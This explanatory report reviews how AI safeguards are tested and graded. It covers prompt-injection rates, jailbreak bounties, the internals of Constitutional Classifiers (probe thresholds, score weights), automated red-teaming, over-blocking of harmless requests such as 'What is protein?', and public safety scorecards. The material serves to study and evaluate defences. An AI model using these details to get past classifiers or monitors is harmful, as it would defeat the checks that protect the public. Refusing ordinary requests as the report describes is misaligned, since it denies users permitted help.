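Even a very low published attack success rate can mean many successful attacks. Anthropic points out that one hidden instruction on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't need to try the same victim repeatedly. If 100,000 agents read the page and the attack works 0.2% of the time, which is Opus 5's rate for a single attempt, it compromises 200 of them. The number could be much lower, because the benchmark uses unusually strong attacks and customers' agents have extra safeguards. It could also be much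 higher if the page matches the one kind of task in which the model is weak.

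## Attack tests for jailbreaks

Success is harder to judge for a jailbreak than for a prompt injection, because the attacker usually wants information instead of an action. For example, someone has to decide whether an answer about a pathogen is accurate and detailed enough to be dangerous.

Experts now need hours to jailbreak the best-defended products, up from minutes. They still succeed, and some other products remain easy to jailbreak.

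### The layers of protection

Besides training a model to refuse and screening its traffic with classifiers, developers check who is using the model. Organisations can apply to Anthropic for looser safeguards through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* mentions exempting trusted users from some classifiers. Software and staff also review past activity for patterns of misuse across many requests. To allow this review, Anthropic keeps most customers' records from its newest models for 30 days, according to Help Net Security.

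The layers can work together. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

Most published tests cover only some of the layers of defense. OpenAI's jailbreak tests for Astra attack the model without its classifiers, so they measure only the model's trained refusals. Anthropic's bug bounties test the model and classifiers together, but participants have permission to attack. When the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's biology safeguards, OpenAI switched off some of its enforcement so that the testers could study individual parts of the safeguards. A real attacker who sent thousands of suspicious prompts might be banned before finding a jailbreak, but the distillation campaigns against Claude show that some attackers can open thousands of accounts.

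### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has described one of its classifier systems in detail. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain how they built it:

1. They write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is forbidden. (This is not the same document as Claude's Constitution.)
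2. A language model without safety training writes example requests and answers for each category.
3. Software adds variety by translating and paraphrasing the examples and disguising them in ways known from earlier jailbreaks.
4. They train two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's request. The other checks the answer as the model writes it and cuts it off if it seems to be turning harmful.

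To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to a bug bounty and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The targets were ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 3,200 to 7,400 hours trying, and none got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed, but a software error had let part of an answer through after the classifier flagged it.

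The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more usable version, which covered chemical weapons. In automated tests, the protected model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. The refusal rate for ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the model needed 23.7% more computing power. Both systems' results are encouraging, but only the prototype was tested by people, who spent thousands of hours attacking it.

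### The 2026 version

The original classifiers read the request and the answer separately, so they missed some attacks in which the harm was recognisable only from the two together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced them with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer alongside the request. This cost 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, they added a linear probe, the kind of simple detector that did better than sparse autoencoders in Google DeepMind's tests. The final system works like this:

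1. The probe reads Claude's internal activations as it answers. This costs almost nothing, because the model computes them anyway.
2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange. This happened for about 5.5% of traffic.
3. The system combines the two scores (0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier) and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

The errors of the probe and the separate classifier overlap less than those of two separate classifiers, which is useful evidence that the second layer adds protection. Of about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, roughly 1.4% got past a probe alone, and fewer got past a probe and classifier together.

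Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to attack four designs. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attack queries | Ordinary requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
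| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final design's clearest improvement is its lower cost. It would add less than 1% to the cost of running a model, assuming the original design still added about 24%.

The gain for ordinary users is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% of requests that the final system blocked with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But when they ran the original design themselves, it blocked only 0.073%, so most of that drop didn't come from the new design. Two of the intermediate designs blocked fewer requests than the final one.

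The evidence on security is also weaker than it looks, because testers found so few jailbreaks. If the final system were as easy to break as the original, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The test can't show that the final system is harder to break than either intermediate design. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the bounty's rules and questions changed over time.

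### How testers measure success

The simplest measure is the share of a fixed set of attacks that a model resists. This test is easy to repeat, but the choice of attacks can make a new model look better than it is. OpenAI built its fixed set for Astra from attacks that software had designed to beat earlier GPT models, so, as OpenAI points out, those models did worse on it. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training, to check whether Astra had merely learned to resist familiar attacks.

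Adaptive attacks are a harder test than fixed ones. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used four families of automated attack to try to get the models to comply with 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three AI judges checked each apparent success. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost always failed, and most successes came from adaptive attacks. OpenAI also tests Astra with attackers that adapt over a conversation, and counts the model as successful only if it resists every allowed attempt.

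Another approach is to measure how much expert time or money it takes to find a universal jailbreak. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, because a defence that takes months to break will deter more attackers than one that takes an afternoon. But researchers don't agree on what "universal" means. Sharma and colleagues required answers to all ten questions, while the non-profit FAR.AI requires success on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

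The results of a bug bounty depend on who takes part and how much the company pays. An attacker who could earn more by selling a jailbreak has little reason to report it for $15,000.

### How serious a jailbreak is

Getting past a safeguard doesn't always produce a useful answer. Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4 and gave it hard science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. An attacker who isn't an expert might not notice the mistakes. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that do less damage to the model's abilities.

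Anthropic judges the severity of jailbreaks in its bounties by using language models to write a checklist of details that a useful answer would contain, then counting how many appear in the jailbroken model's answer. This makes results comparable, but a high count doesn't prove that the instructions would work in a laboratory.

Judging the severity of jailbreaks became urgent in June 2026, when Amazon researchers got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and to demonstrate how to exploit one of them. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until the controls were lifted. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor because, according to its report *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and all the models it tested could produce the same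 demonstration.

Anthropic has since proposed four criteria for scoring a jailbreak, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

A shared scale would help settle disputes over whether a jailbreak is real. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes one such dispute, in which a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 soon after launch and Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak. The scale would work better if someone other than the developer did the scoring. Oddly, the first criterion also makes the same jailbreak less "severe" whenever a competitor releases a more capable model with weak safeguards.

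### What "no universal jailbreak found" means

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final Constitutional Classifiers system without finding a jailbreak that answered all eight questions. Such a jailbreak might still exist. If it would take these people 2,000 hours to find on average, and their chance of finding it is the same in every hour, a test of this length would miss it 42% of the time. Ten people working full-time for six months, or about 10,000 hours, would miss it less than 1% of the time. A defence that passes a bug bounty could therefore still fail against a well-funded team.

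The testers' skill matters as much as their hours. The bounty for the design with two classifiers in sequence also produced no jailbreak that answered all eight questions in detail. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this design, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The bounty's result alone would have made the system look much more secure.

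Two tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models show a similar contrast. In July 2026 FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four developers' models and estimated what it would cost an attacker with the same tools to find a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these results:

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 across all subjects; $24 for cyberattacks alone |
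| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None found; probably over $14,000 |

The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6 up to launch, according to the security blog Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card. Some took only hours to find, although the testers had extensive inside knowledge of the system.

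Both results can be right. FAR.AI built its attacks from known techniques and deliberately left some out, while the institute's experts could tailor theirs to the system. OpenAI may also have fixed the weaknesses the institute reported. FAR.AI warns that its ranking doesn't certify any model as safe, and says that on some models a skilled attacker could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The low cost of breaking the two weaker models may be its most useful finding, since an attacker can choose which model to use.

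### How long the institute's experts needed

The best-known evidence of progress comes from the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI's) *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. It compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse on the first system. The second required a new attack and more than seven hours of work, about 40 times as much effort.

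| When reported | System | Subject | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | First of two leading systems | Biology | 10 minutes |
| 2025 | Second, released six months later | Biology | Over 7 hours |
| December 2025 | Not named | Biology | 5 hours |
| December 2025 | Not named | Other harmful requests | 10 minutes |
| May 2026 | OpenAI's newest ChatGPT | Hacking | About 6 hours |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Hacking | Hours, for some attacks |

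The December figures are from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team (Davies, 2025). The May figure is from The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

The rows don't form a single trend. Six hours in May 2026 doesn't indicate weaker defences than seven hours in 2025, because the tests covered different subjects and biology has had some of the strongest defences. Attackers' tools have also improved, and in February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If experts with better tools still need six hours, the defences may have become stronger. The institute could separate the effects of better tools and stronger defences by timing the same team, with the same tools, on an old system and a new one.

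By the time of its trends report, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Safeguards varied widely between products and subjects, and more capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public contest, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute attributes the differences in safeguards mostly to how much effort each company puts into its defences.

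### Automated attacks against the bug bounties

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that an automated red-teaming system had outdone its bug bounties. This is the comparison that completed its roadmap goal on red-teaming. It used the bounties that Anthropic had run between 20 April and 11 September on its classifiers for biological weapons, and worked as follows:

1. The bounties had eight questions and covered three generations of the classifiers in Anthropic's products, which makes 24 pairs of question and classifier.
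2. The automated system attacked the same 24 pairs.
3. For each pair, Anthropic compared the system's result with the best that any person had submitted.

The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairs and tied it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had lasted weeks to months. The pairs aren't independent, since they share questions and the classifiers probably resemble each other, but this result would be very unlikely if people and the system were equally good.

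The result shows that Anthropic has become better at finding attacks, but not that its classifiers have become harder to break. If anything, it suggests that the bounties had understated the classifiers' weaknesses, because the system nearly always did better than the best person. An attacker who built a similar system might also need only days, though account checks and later review could still hinder them.

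Anthropic's short summary leaves out much of what readers need to judge the test, including how harmful the extracted answers were, whether any one attack worked on all eight questions, whether the system had the same access as the human participants, whether it had learned from their submissions, and how much computing it used. Anthropic has promised a fuller account.

The system could still lead to stronger defences if Anthropic trains new classifiers on the attacks it finds. The company could then show progress by publishing how long the system takes to break each generation of classifiers. An increase from one day to two weeks would be good evidence, provided that the system hadn't become weaker at attacking.

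### Requests blocked by mistake

A developer can stop almost every jailbreak by blocking almost everything, so when it measures security it also needs to measure the harm to ordinary users. Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past the limit may still reach only harmless material.

Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the safeguards activated in under 5% of sessions on average at launch in June. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% of requests that the Constitutional Classifiers blocked, because a session may contain many requests and Fable's safeguards covered more subjects. Users whose requests are blocked get an answer from a less capable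 model instead of a refusal. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" set off the safeguards. After the Amazon report, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

Since then, Anthropic has reported large reductions:

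| Date | Model | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology blocks |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 85% fewer biology blocks; roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks per session for some users |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 overall, with 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology |

The August figure comes from Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the September figures from Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and the November figures from Help Net Security. The two 85% figures may describe the same improvement, so multiplying them could count it twice. If they do, and the November reduction came on top of it, biology blocks have fallen to about 9% of their level before August. The November figures also imply that about three-quarters of Fable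 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity, assuming few concerned anything else.

These figures count all blocks, including correct ones. They could fall because the classifiers got better at distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones, or because Anthropic accepted more risk. Anthropic has a commercial reason to reduce blocks. The founder of one firm that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the blocks. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. It could support this claim by running its automated red-teaming system on both versions and publishing the results next to the block rates.

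OpenAI plots how safely Astra handles harmful requests together with how often it refuses harmless ones, and reports that the model improves on its predecessors in both. These tests also leave out the classifiers and other safeguards that customers encounter, so they don't show how often the finished product blocks a legitimate request.

### Open-weight models

Releasing a model's weights removes most of these protections, just as theft would. The developer also can't fix a weakness in copies that people have already downloaded. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

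A more promising defence is to remove certain harmful material from the training data. UK AISI describes early evidence that this can prevent a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving useful ones, though it isn't yet clear how precise or effective it is. To test such a model, researchers would need to remove its refusals, try to teach it the missing material, and then measure what it can do.

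## Scorecards compiled from public documents

Each developer runs attack tests under its own conditions, so the results are hard to compare between companies. People who compile scorecards ask the same questions about every company and look for the answers mainly in what it has published. They can cover a dozen developers at once, including some that would never give them access. But they usually can't check whether a company's claims about itself are true.

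Two scorecards come out regularly. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only disclosure, while the AI Safety Index grades safety more broadly and includes disclosure as one part.

### How the Transparency Index works

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have published three editions of the Transparency Index, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. Each edition has 100 indicators, and a company scores either one point or zero on each. The 2025 edition, by Wan and colleagues, has 34 indicators on what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use afterwards. It defines each indicator, explains what earns the point, and gives an example of a good enough answer.

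The 2025 scoring had four stages:

1. The team asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models, answering every indicator. A company could use its report to publish information for the first time. Seven companies agreed.
2. The team wrote the reports for six other companies it considered important, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, using public documents.
3. Two team members scored each answer separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion.
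4. Each company saw its draft scores and could dispute them or supply more information.

The last stage raised scores by almost 10 points on average. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into the process.

To earn a point on one indicator, a developer must disclose the type and amount of the main hardware used to build the model. In 2024 Meta answered that it had used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which covers both. In 2025 it answered that training Llama 4 had taken 7.38 million hours of computing on H100 chips. This gives the type of chip but not the number, since 10,000 chips could do that work in a month and 20,000 in half the time. Meta therefore got no point, although its new answer is arguably more useful for estimating how much computation the model needed.

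### Did companies become less transparent?

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025 (the paper's abstract gives 40). The table shows most of the companies scored in 2025.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
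| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | Not scored | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Not scored | Not scored | 26 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | Not scored | Not scored | 14 |
| Midjourney | Not scored | Not scored | 14 |

The 17-point fall in the average overstates how much companies changed. The average for the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by only 5 to 6 points. Most of the remaining fall comes from changes in which companies the team scored. The four newcomers averaged 21.5 points in 2025, while the five companies that dropped out had averaged more than 60 in 2024.

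Even the smaller fall compares scores from two different tests. In 2025 the team kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 from old ones, sometimes making them stricter, and added 55 new ones. A company that disclosed the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, while those whose reports the index team wrote averaged 25. Wan and colleagues think the gap exists mainly because companies can disclose information that outsiders could not find. Companies that decline to take part may also be more secretive in general.

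These changes make Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 hard to interpret. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. The team also scores only one flagship model per company, and Mistral's was open-weight in 2024 but closed in 2025. Its lower score reflects a more closed flagship, less cooperation and a different test, in unknown proportions.

Meta's fall from 60 to 31 is better evidence of growing secrecy, because Meta submitted a report in both years. It also disclosed less on some questions asked both times. In 2024 it cited a technical report for Llama 2 that listed the kinds of harmful content the model should avoid. It published no technical report for Llama 4 and did not give that information anywhere else. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not answer that question in 2025.

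The record since 2023 is more mixed. The average score of the six companies that have appeared in all three editions rose from 36 in 2023 to 43 in 2025, although it was higher in 2024. Amazon and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs account for most of the gain. Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores of the six in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.

No 2026 edition appears to have come out yet. The latest scores describe models that were flagships in May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3. They don't cover the long system cards of autumn 2026 or any effect of California's disclosure law.

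Wan and colleagues expected scores to improve once the EU required developers to publish summaries of their training data, but the early signs were poor. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) graded five public summaries in March 2026, five months before enforcement began. Four passed, including those for small open models from Hugging Face and Swiss AI, but OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. If small research teams can write a good summary, the work involved is a weak excuse for a large company. Large companies may have stronger reasons not to publish, however, since many of them face copyright lawsuits over their training data.

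### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the fourth edition of a scorecard that the institute issues about twice a year. It covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing.

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside reviewers, most of them academics such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, then graded the companies from A+ to F. Each reviewer graded only the areas that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on), averaged them within each area, and then averaged the six area scores.

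| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Information sharing | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | F |

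Small differences in score can change a company's letter grade. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, missing the 2.3 needed for a C+ by 0.02, although one sentence in the index still gives it a C+. If five reviewers graded a given area and one of them had graded OpenAI a full letter higher there, its overall score across the six areas would have risen by 1 ÷ (5 × 6), or about 0.03, which is enough for a C+. Large gaps, such as the one between the top three companies and the bottom five, are more trustworthy.

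Unlike Stanford's index, the information-sharing grade covers more than disclosure. Some of its ten indicators concern disclosure, such as whether a company publishes its system prompts and describes how its models should behave. Others concern whether the company signed voluntary commitments, how it engages with proposed safety laws, whether it answered the institute's own survey, and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could be fully open about its models and still lose marks for disagreeing with that statement. Reviewers were free to ignore this indicator, but readers can't tell whether they did.

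The two scorecards rank some companies differently. DeepSeek scored one point more than Meta on the Transparency Index, partly because of its disclosures about computing. In the AI Safety Index, Meta got a D+ for information sharing and DeepSeek got a D-.

Mistral objected to its last place, arguing in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the index penalises open models, since its customers can download its weights and build in the safety controls they need. The objection has some merit, because one indicator is whether a company stops users from removing safeguards through further training, which is much harder once the weights are public. But DeepSeek and Alibaba also release weights and scored higher, so openness doesn't fully explain why Mistral came last.

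Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several prominent reviewers share its concerns. A panel with other views might have given higher grades to companies that do little about extreme risks but perform well on ordinary safety benchmarks. The panel's views affect the grades most in existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future AI systems and in which no company scored above a D+.

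### Weakened pledges

The index's most important finding on safety policy is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped commitments to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what other companies did, but now says it would consider a pause, depending partly on its competitors. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. The reviewers found that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier commitments. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

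Public documents are good evidence that a company has changed its commitments, because anyone can compare the old wording with the new, but they are worse evidence of what the company will do. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model in November, months after it had weakened its pledge. But if a company pauses only when it chooses to, outsiders have little basis for holding it to a pause next time.

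The same problem of enforcement runs through the reviewers' comments on safety frameworks. To grade the frameworks, the Future of Life Institute used a set of indicators from SaferAI, a non-profit that also publishes its own framework ratings. They cover four questions:

- how the company identifies risks
- whether it turns them into measurable thresholds
- what protections it applies
- who has the authority to enforce the framework

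The reviewers considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed, and praised Google DeepMind for linking its thresholds to RAND's security levels. They found the same weaknesses at most companies. Few thresholds are numerical, so an outsider can't tell which test result would trigger stronger protection. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. xAI's framework doesn't specify who has the authority to decide, so the reviewers called its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

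xAI got a D for that framework, while Alibaba and Z.ai, which have not published one, got a D-. The reviewers evidently gave little credit for a framework that nobody has to follow. That is a sensible way to grade, and it makes these ratings more informative than a count of how many companies have published frameworks. Still, the reviewers were rating documents. A company with a strong framework could ignore it, and one with a weak framework could be more careful than its policy requires.

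### What the scorecards cover on interpretability and attacks

Neither scorecard directly measures how well companies understand their models or how well they protect the weights. The table shows the closest indicators.

| Subject | Transparency Index | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Whether users can see the text a model produces before its answer | Published safety research, including on interpretability |
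| Resistance to attacks | Disclosure of defences, of tests of those defences, and of security incidents; bug bounties | Safety benchmarks; protection against users who train safeguards away; bug bounties |
| Theft of weights | Disclosure of measures to prevent it | No separate indicator |

The interpretability indicators cover activity and access. The AI Safety Index credits companies for publishing research, even though the experiments described earlier show that a method can lead to many papers and still help little in finding a model's flaws. A better indicator isn't easy to write. Stanford HAI reports that the standardised data needed to track progress on explainability over time does not exist.

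One reviewer for the AI Safety Index rejected interpretability as a company's main technical safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". The reviewer also objected that interpretability addresses only "most" problems, and that studying a model's internals ignores the setting in which people use it. The first objection is right about audits before release, since finding a hidden flaw doesn't help unless the company then fixes the model or holds it back. But detection can be part of prevention if a company acts on it automatically, as Anthropic does with the probe in its latest jailbreak classifiers.

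The objection about the setting is stronger. Even if researchers fully understood a model and found nothing wrong with it, a customer could connect it to a payment system with no limit on transfers. A single successful prompt injection could then be very expensive.

The panel was also sceptical of chain-of-thought monitoring. One reviewer called it "an untrustworthy post-hoc fine-tuning method" that companies present as a view of the model's real reasoning. This criticism goes too far, because even unfaithful reasoning can help a monitor detect misbehaviour.

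The indicators on attacks have a different weakness. The Transparency Index gives a company a point for disclosing tests of how well its safeguards work, whatever the results. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned that point in 2025, and no company published enough for others to repeat the tests. The benchmarks in the AI Safety Index measure models' behaviour, but the institute treats good scores on them as a minimum. The benchmarks also don't replace testing with adaptive attacks.

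Prompt injection mainly threatens agents, which neither scorecard grades separately. Staufer and colleagues document 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), using public information and correspondence with developers. They found that most of the developers shared little about safety or evaluations, so customers will often lack the information to compare agents' resistance to attack.

### Weight security and the White House commitments

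In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including one to protect their model weights. Wang and colleagues later scored 16 companies on whether public evidence showed them keeping these commitments. As Wan and colleagues recount, weight security had the least evidence of any commitment. Eleven of the 16 companies had published nothing about it by the end of 2024.

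The results were better in the 2025 Transparency Index, where 8 of 13 companies earned the point on theft by disclosing the measures they use to stop people from copying or releasing their weights without permission. The two studies cover different sets of companies, so the figures don't show a simple rise from 5 in 16 to 8 in 13. But Wan and colleagues say that some companies disclosed their measures for the first time because of the index.

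They also address the worry that disclosure helps thieves, arguing that their indicator requires so little detail that answering it reduces a company's security little, if at all. Anthropic and Google both cite security as a reason for withholding other information but answered this question well enough to earn the point, which supports the argument.

The low level of detail also limits what a reader can learn from the point. A company can describe its access controls without revealing whether they would stop a criminal gang, let alone a state. The Future of Life Institute writes that it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their weights, because they rarely disclose it. This is consistent with the count of 8 in 13, because many companies now say what kinds of protection they use, but a reader still can't tell how good the protection is.

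### What a missing disclosure means

A scorecard based on public documents can make a company look careless when it is only secretive. If two developers both hire experts to attack their models for a month before each release, but only one discloses it, the other gets a lower grade for the same testing. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to separate poor transparency from poor practice. It surveys companies partly to fill gaps in the public record, but four of the nine companies did not answer the latest survey. The institute also has to assume that companies' official statements are true.

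The problem is smaller for the Transparency Index, which is meant to measure only disclosure. Some companies openly admit that they are withholding information. Anthropic said the information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google gave more specific reasons in some cases, for example that details of its training data could help people poison it. A low score in such cases correctly records a decision to keep something secret, and is misleading only if a reader takes it to mean that the company does nothing.

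Assessors sometimes miss information that is public. For the six companies that didn't write their own reports, Wan and colleagues searched by hand and also ran an AI agent built on Claude. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that the people had missed, and for an average of 8 it missed information that they had found. The team combined the two searches before scoring, and not every find would have earned a point. But people searching alone may miss a lot, and even the combined search may have left gaps.

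### Easy points

Companies can also gain points for disclosing useless information. Wan and colleagues admit that this sometimes happened in earlier editions, when a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

Stricter rules don't solve the problem of weighting, because every point counts the same in the total. All 13 companies got a point for publishing their terms of use, and none got the point for disclosing how far a model's training data overlaps with the tests used to evaluate it. The second disclosure matters much more for judging a model, because a model that has already seen the questions can do well without having the ability being tested. A company could therefore raise its score by publishing its organisation chart before it disclosed anything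 about its training data.

IBM scored 95 by following the rules closely. Almost all its answers use the format of the examples that the team supplied, but they aren't trivial. IBM was the only company to name its sources of licensed data, and one of two to say what its model had cost to build, which it put at $10 million. A model that cheap is very different from a frontier model, whose design may be worth far more to competitors. IBM's score therefore shows that a commercial developer can make near-complete disclosures, but not that doing so would be as easy for OpenAI or Google.

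The assessors may also have conflicts of interest. The Stanford centre behind the index has partnerships with IBM and Google, and one of the researchers joined Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose both facts, and say that the partnerships did not affect the results and that they had finalised the scores before their colleague changed jobs. The team publishes each company's report, so anyone can check whether an answer deserved its point.

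### When reviewers disagree

The grades in the AI Safety Index are harder to check because the institute publishes the evidence its reviewers saw but keeps their individual grades confidential. A company with a C in some area could have received a C from every reviewer, or a B from half of them and a D from the rest, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

In their published comments on governance and accountability at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found too little information to judge. Others noted in the companies' favour that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower. The first group's caution seems wiser, since a company may have no reported complaints because it has no channel for them.

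Reviewers can also choose how to weight the evidence, which adds to the disagreement. OpenAI, for example, did well on safety benchmarks but is being sued over deaths that families link to its chatbot. A reviewer who cared most about benchmarks would give it a higher grade on current harms than one who cared most about the lawsuits. OpenAI's C on current harms may be an average of these two views.

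In its limitations section, the institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their judgement and treating every company consistently. Fixed weights would make the grades easier to reproduce, but would also bring back the problem of easy points, because companies would know exactly how much each disclosure counted. A simpler improvement would be to publish each company's highest and lowest grades in each area, without naming the reviewers.

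## Outside evaluators with access to the companies

Some evaluators get to test unreleased models, read internal records or question staff. They can check things that can't be checked in a scorecard compiled from public documents, such as whether a company left its worst evidence out of a risk report. But they depend on the company's cooperation, and often let it remove confidential material before they publish.

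### Levels of access

The table sets out six levels of access. An evaluator may have one without the others.

| Access | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Whether attacks work against the product that customers use | Which safeguard stopped a failed attack |
| Pre-release model | Whether the company's test results hold up, while it can still fix a problem | Whether the released version behaves the same way |
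| Model without safeguards | What a thief or a successful jailbreaker could do with it | How well the safeguards work |
| Full written reasoning | How monitorable the model is, and whether it cheated in a test | Anything the model doesn't write down |
| Internal documents | Whether a public report matches the private evidence | Whether the private evidence is accurate |
| Staff and systems | Whether monitoring and security controls work in practice | Anything outside the agreed scope |

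Claims about interpretability are the hardest to check, because an outside evaluator needs access to the model's internal activations. That requires having the weights or running tools on the company's own systems. An evaluator who has only documents can check only whether the company has described its findings accurately.

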